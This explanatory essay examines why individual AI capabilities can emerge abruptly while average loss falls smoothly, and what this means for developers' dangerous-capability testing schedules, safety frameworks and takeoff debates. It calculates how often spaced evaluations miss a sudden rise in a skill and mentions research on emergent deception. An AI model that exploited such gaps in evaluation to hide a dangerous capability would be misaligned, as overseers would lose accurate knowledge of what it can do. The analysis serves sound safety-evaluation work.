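Developers can often predict a new model's average loss before they train it, but not which tasks the model will be able to do. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic described this contrast and compared it to the weather, where a single day is harder to forecast than the average for a season. Any one task is a tiny part of what a model does, so performance on it can change quickly while the overall loss falls smoothly.

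In multitask sparse parity, the hundredth skill accounts for only 0.05% of the initial average loss, so a forecast of the average loss accurate to within 1% would not show whether the network had learned that skill.

The jumps in Ganguli and colleagues' examples are less sharp than they look. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit additions right. The 13-billion-parameter model got 8% right and the 175-billion-parameter model 80%. GPT-3 had no model between those two sizes, so the rise from 8% to 80% may have been spread over a 13-fold increase in size. On the MMLU exam, DeepMind's Gopher models scored under 30% below 6 billion parameters and 60% at 280 billion, an even wider gap in size.

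Ganguli and colleagues also describe surprises in which a finished model has a capability that nobody notices until someone enters the right input. These surprises don't involve a jump in capability, and parity is irrelevant to them because researchers who train a network on parity know exactly what to test.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by independent experts for governments, similarly says that how and why models acquire new capabilities is "often difficult to predict, even for developers" (quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*). According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the report lists this unpredictability among the obstacles to managing risk, along with poor understanding of how models work and commercial incentives against transparency.

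OpenAI nevertheless wants to base safety thresholds partly on an average. Its *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) proposes that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds. It favours defining these thresholds by perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss per token, so a model that predicts text well has low perplexity.

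Suppose a skill matters for one token in 100,000, and learning it raises the probability of the correct token from 1% to nearly 100%. The average loss falls by 0.000046 nats and the perplexity by about 0.005%. This change is too small for any practical threshold to detect, however important the skill is.

Developers could still use perplexity to decide when to start testing, if skills have thresholds in the pretraining loss like those that Du and colleagues found. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports.

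### How often developers test

Since 2023, AI developers have published safety policies that commit them to testing their models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of them address when or how often the tests take place.

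Anthropic's first policy set the most explicit testing intervals. According to the rule quoted in the forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Anthropic had to test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", even in the middle of a training run, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better algorithms.

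In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval from three months to six. It had finished its latest tests three days late and said that the longer interval would avoid rushed, lower-quality work. The forum post objects that the new version required only a "routine" check of whether a full assessment was due, instead of guaranteeing one every six months.

The table summarises the current rules of several developers, with Anthropic's first policy for comparison. The entries for Microsoft, Naver and Amazon come from METR.

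| Developer | Around a release | During training or between releases |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | No separate rule quoted | Every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Risk analysis of any significantly more capable model | Risk report every three to six months |
| Google, April 2026 | Full assessment before a new frontier model's first external deployment | Check for new capabilities on various checkpoints after post-training |
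| OpenAI, April 2025 | Every frontier model planned for external deployment | A checkpoint during development, if forecasts suggest a severe risk |
| Microsoft | Before deployment | During and after pretraining, and at least every six months |
| Naver | No separate rule quoted | Every three months, or sooner after a sixfold gain in performance |
| Amazon | Before deployment | During training and before major updates |

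The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer ties tests to an amount of computation. Its risk reports cover all publicly deployed models and some internal ones. If Anthropic finds that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of the finding. This deadline does not limit how long a new capability can go unnoticed.

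Google also has no fixed testing interval. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), an "alert threshold" is meant to flag that a model might reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. Google may test more often if progress is too fast for this safety buffer to be adequate. The approach works if there is some sign of a capability before it becomes dangerous, but scores on a parity plateau show almost none.

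OpenAI's rules may soon change. By August 2026 it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. When OpenAI announced the 2025 version in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it said it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and introduced evaluations that it could run more frequently.

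Legal rules and official codes leave the spacing of tests largely to developers. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, which can depend on time, computation or stage of development, and a full assessment before putting a model on the market. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments by the time they deploy a new frontier model, and to report on the risks from internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

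Some developers use general performance to decide whether to run tests for specific dangerous skills. G42, a company based in Abu Dhabi, presumes its model is below a danger threshold if another company's model that is definitely below that threshold scores higher on relevant public benchmarks. Google relies partly on general benchmarks to decide whether to reassess a later version of a model, although it may also run light versions of its specific tests. Such screening can miss a rare skill that barely affects general performance, but testing for that skill directly avoids the problem.

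### How far apart tests can be

Forecasters can use Nam and colleagues' logistic model to calculate what a testing interval would miss. When a model of fixed size is training, computation grows in proportion to the number of steps. A skill that starts at a thousandth of its final strength goes from 10% to 90% of that strength as training grows by a factor of 1.93, so the whole rise can fall between two tests if the number of steps doubles from one to the next. For example, a skill that reaches 10% at step 51,000 reaches 90% at about step 98,600. Tests at steps 50,000 and 100,000 would find strengths of 9% and 91%. If the number of steps quadruples between tests, from 25,000 to 100,000, they would find 1% and 91%.

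A doubling would rarely miss the whole rise, however. Suppose the rise takes a factor of w in training, the tests are a factor of s apart, and the rise is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale. If w is smaller than s, the chance that no test falls within the rise is

1 − ln w / ln s.

The table compares the logistic model with the simplified four-block parity network, in which almost all of the fall in error comes in the last 4% of the time.

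| Course of the rise | Factor in training | Missed by tests 2× apart | Missed by tests 4× apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, starting at a thousandth of full strength | 1.93 | 5% | 52% |
| Logistic, starting at a millionth | 1.38 | 54% | 77% |
| Four-block parity network | 1.04 | 94% | 97% |

A developer would need about 11 tests over a thousandfold increase in training to be certain that at least one falls within the rise in the first case, 22 in the second and 170 in the third. Even then, a test near the end of the rise would give little warning. In the first case, if the developer tests each time training doubles, the chance that at least one test takes place while the skill is between 10% and 50% is only about 55%.

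More sensitive tests can compensate for a longer interval between tests. If a test can detect a skill at 1% of its final strength, the window in the first case widens from 1.93-fold to 3.9-fold, and a test will almost always fall within it even when tests are spaced fourfold apart. Better tests help much less with the parity network. Halfway through training, its accuracy is about 50.01%, and it would take tens of millions of examples to distinguish this from chance.

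The same calculation applies to safety buffers. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer, so that testing would provide a warning while a model was still well short of a dangerous capability. In the first logistic case, a skill has less than 0.5% of its final strength after a sixth of the training it needs to reach 90%. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that its methods could not confidently predict such buffers. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving "more smoothly with scale", but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary.

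These figures describe one skill in a model of fixed size, and a test score may rise more or less steeply than the underlying strength. Test intervals set in calendar time are harder to judge, because the amount of training in three or six months varies. A developer that wanted to guard against parity-like jumps would do better to space its tests by training steps, and to save checkpoints often so that it could locate a jump afterward.

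### Jumps between released models

Two recent records seem to give opposite impressions of how smooth progress is. The first is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI, the research organisation that publishes the index, estimated that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. A later analysis, from September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024.

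The second is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive environments whose rules the player has to discover. In *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026, revised in April), the ARC Prize Foundation reported that no leading AI model scored above 0.5%, although people can solve all the environments. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard setup.

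The two records use different units, so 14 points on one are not comparable to 62 points on the other. They are also compatible, because Epoch's index assumes that a model's score on each benchmark follows an S-curve as its general capability grows. A steady rise in the index should therefore come with a steep rise on any benchmark whose difficulty the best models are just reaching.

Progress on ARC-AGI-3 also looks smoother when measured by the odds of success. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, according to the foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026). If the scores are treated as success rates, the odds rose from about 0.005 in March to 0.43 in July and 1.7 in September. They grew roughly threefold a month over the four months to 24 July, and about 2.7-fold a month over the six weeks from then to 3 September. Three scores are too few to establish a trend, but these can be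 explained without a discontinuity.

Such a rise is also not good evidence of a parity-like jump within training. Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.5%, and GPT-6 Astra come from different companies and may differ in size, architecture, training data and reinforcement learning. Developers could also have prepared for this kind of task once the benchmark was public. Any of these differences could produce a large gain between two models even if each learned gradually.

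Changing the software around a model can affect its score as much as switching to a new model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and, on the same day, 99.9% on a setup with OpenAI's features for managing context. The 37-point difference involved no further training and is larger than the gain from Claude Opus 5 to GPT-6 Astra on the standard setup.

Benchmarks also change. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematical problems, was about 5% in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). But the first score was on the original 50 problems and the second was on a corrected set of 43. The correction is unlikely to explain most of the gain, but it makes its size uncertain.

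Checkpoints from a single run, tested with the same software and scoring, would be much better evidence. If the score jumped between neighbouring checkpoints, researchers could use a continuous metric and several seeds to check whether the metric or chance caused the jump. Outsiders rarely have such checkpoints for the largest models, so the best evidence about jumps within training comes from small open models such as Pythia.

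How a developer should respond to a jump depends on its cause. If a skill appears during training, more frequent tests can catch it. If better software brings out an ability the model already had, the developer needs to retest old models whenever the software improves. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows for this by treating the result of any single capability test as a lower bound on what the model could do in real use.

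### The case for and against discontinuous progress

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (2022) that forecasters should expect new kinds of behaviour as models grow. He gave examples from other fields, such as uranium, which sustains a chain reaction only when enough of it is packed closely together. If quantity can produce new kinds of behaviour in machine learning too, extending current trends will miss some important changes.

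Results on sparse parity support the general claim that more of the same training can produce a sudden change, but they concern training time and data more than model size. Widening the networks in Barak and colleagues' experiments sped up learning only to a limited extent, and no result on parity shows that a large enough model will suddenly acquire any particular skill.

In *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization* (2023), Steinhardt suggested two principles for anticipating new capabilities. A capability is likely to appear eventually if it would lower the training loss, and complex strategies tend to replace simpler ones as models and datasets grow. Parity shows that the first principle is little help in predicting when a capability will appear. Solving the task would lower the loss from the start, yet the network may stay on its plateau for a very long time. The second principle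 describes competition between strategies that both work to some extent, but a parity network has no simpler strategy to replace. Nanda and colleagues' network, which replaced memorised sums with a general method, is a better model of that competition.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued for continuity in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He expects that before any very powerful AI system exists, a slightly worse version will exist and have a large effect of its own. Many developers are competing to build useful systems, so they are unlikely to leave a large and easy improvement undiscovered. Schaeffer and colleagues instead support continuity by attributing many apparent jumps to the choice of metric.

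Sparse parity is an exception to the idea that a slightly worse version always comes first, because a partly correct solution is useless. But Christiano's argument is about effects on the whole economy, which depend on a huge number of skills. If these skills arrive at different times, their combined effect can grow smoothly even if each appears suddenly, just as the average loss falls smoothly in multitask sparse parity. Steinhardt could therefore be right about individual skills while Christiano is right about the economy.

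History provides some support for both sides. In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts reported ten events, including the invention of nuclear weapons, that each brought more than a century's worth of progress at earlier rates on some measure. Her group searched for such cases, so the count does not show how common they are, and none involved a neural network.

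Averaging is less reassuring when a single skill matters a great deal. A dangerous capability, for example, might be rare in the training data but have large consequences in use. The average loss weights skills by how often they appear in text, which may differ greatly from how much harm or benefit they can cause.

Many dangerous tasks would require a combination of skills. Suppose a task needs ten, and the model acquires each in a separate jump. A test of the whole task would show no success until the model acquired the tenth skill, when the success rate would rise suddenly. A forecaster who tested the skills separately would see nine of them appear first. But the forecaster would need to know which skills the task requires, and still couldn't tell from these tests when the model would acquire the last one. Measurements of the model's internals might help predict that, but so far researchers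 have mostly applied them after a jump has happened.

The ability to automate AI research, an important capability, seems to be approaching more gradually. Anthropic's earlier policy had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. A single parity-like jump would more likely have taken models from clearly below the threshold at one test to clearly above it at the next. Research draws on many skills, so the averaging argument predicts this gradual approach even if a model learns some of those skills abruptly.
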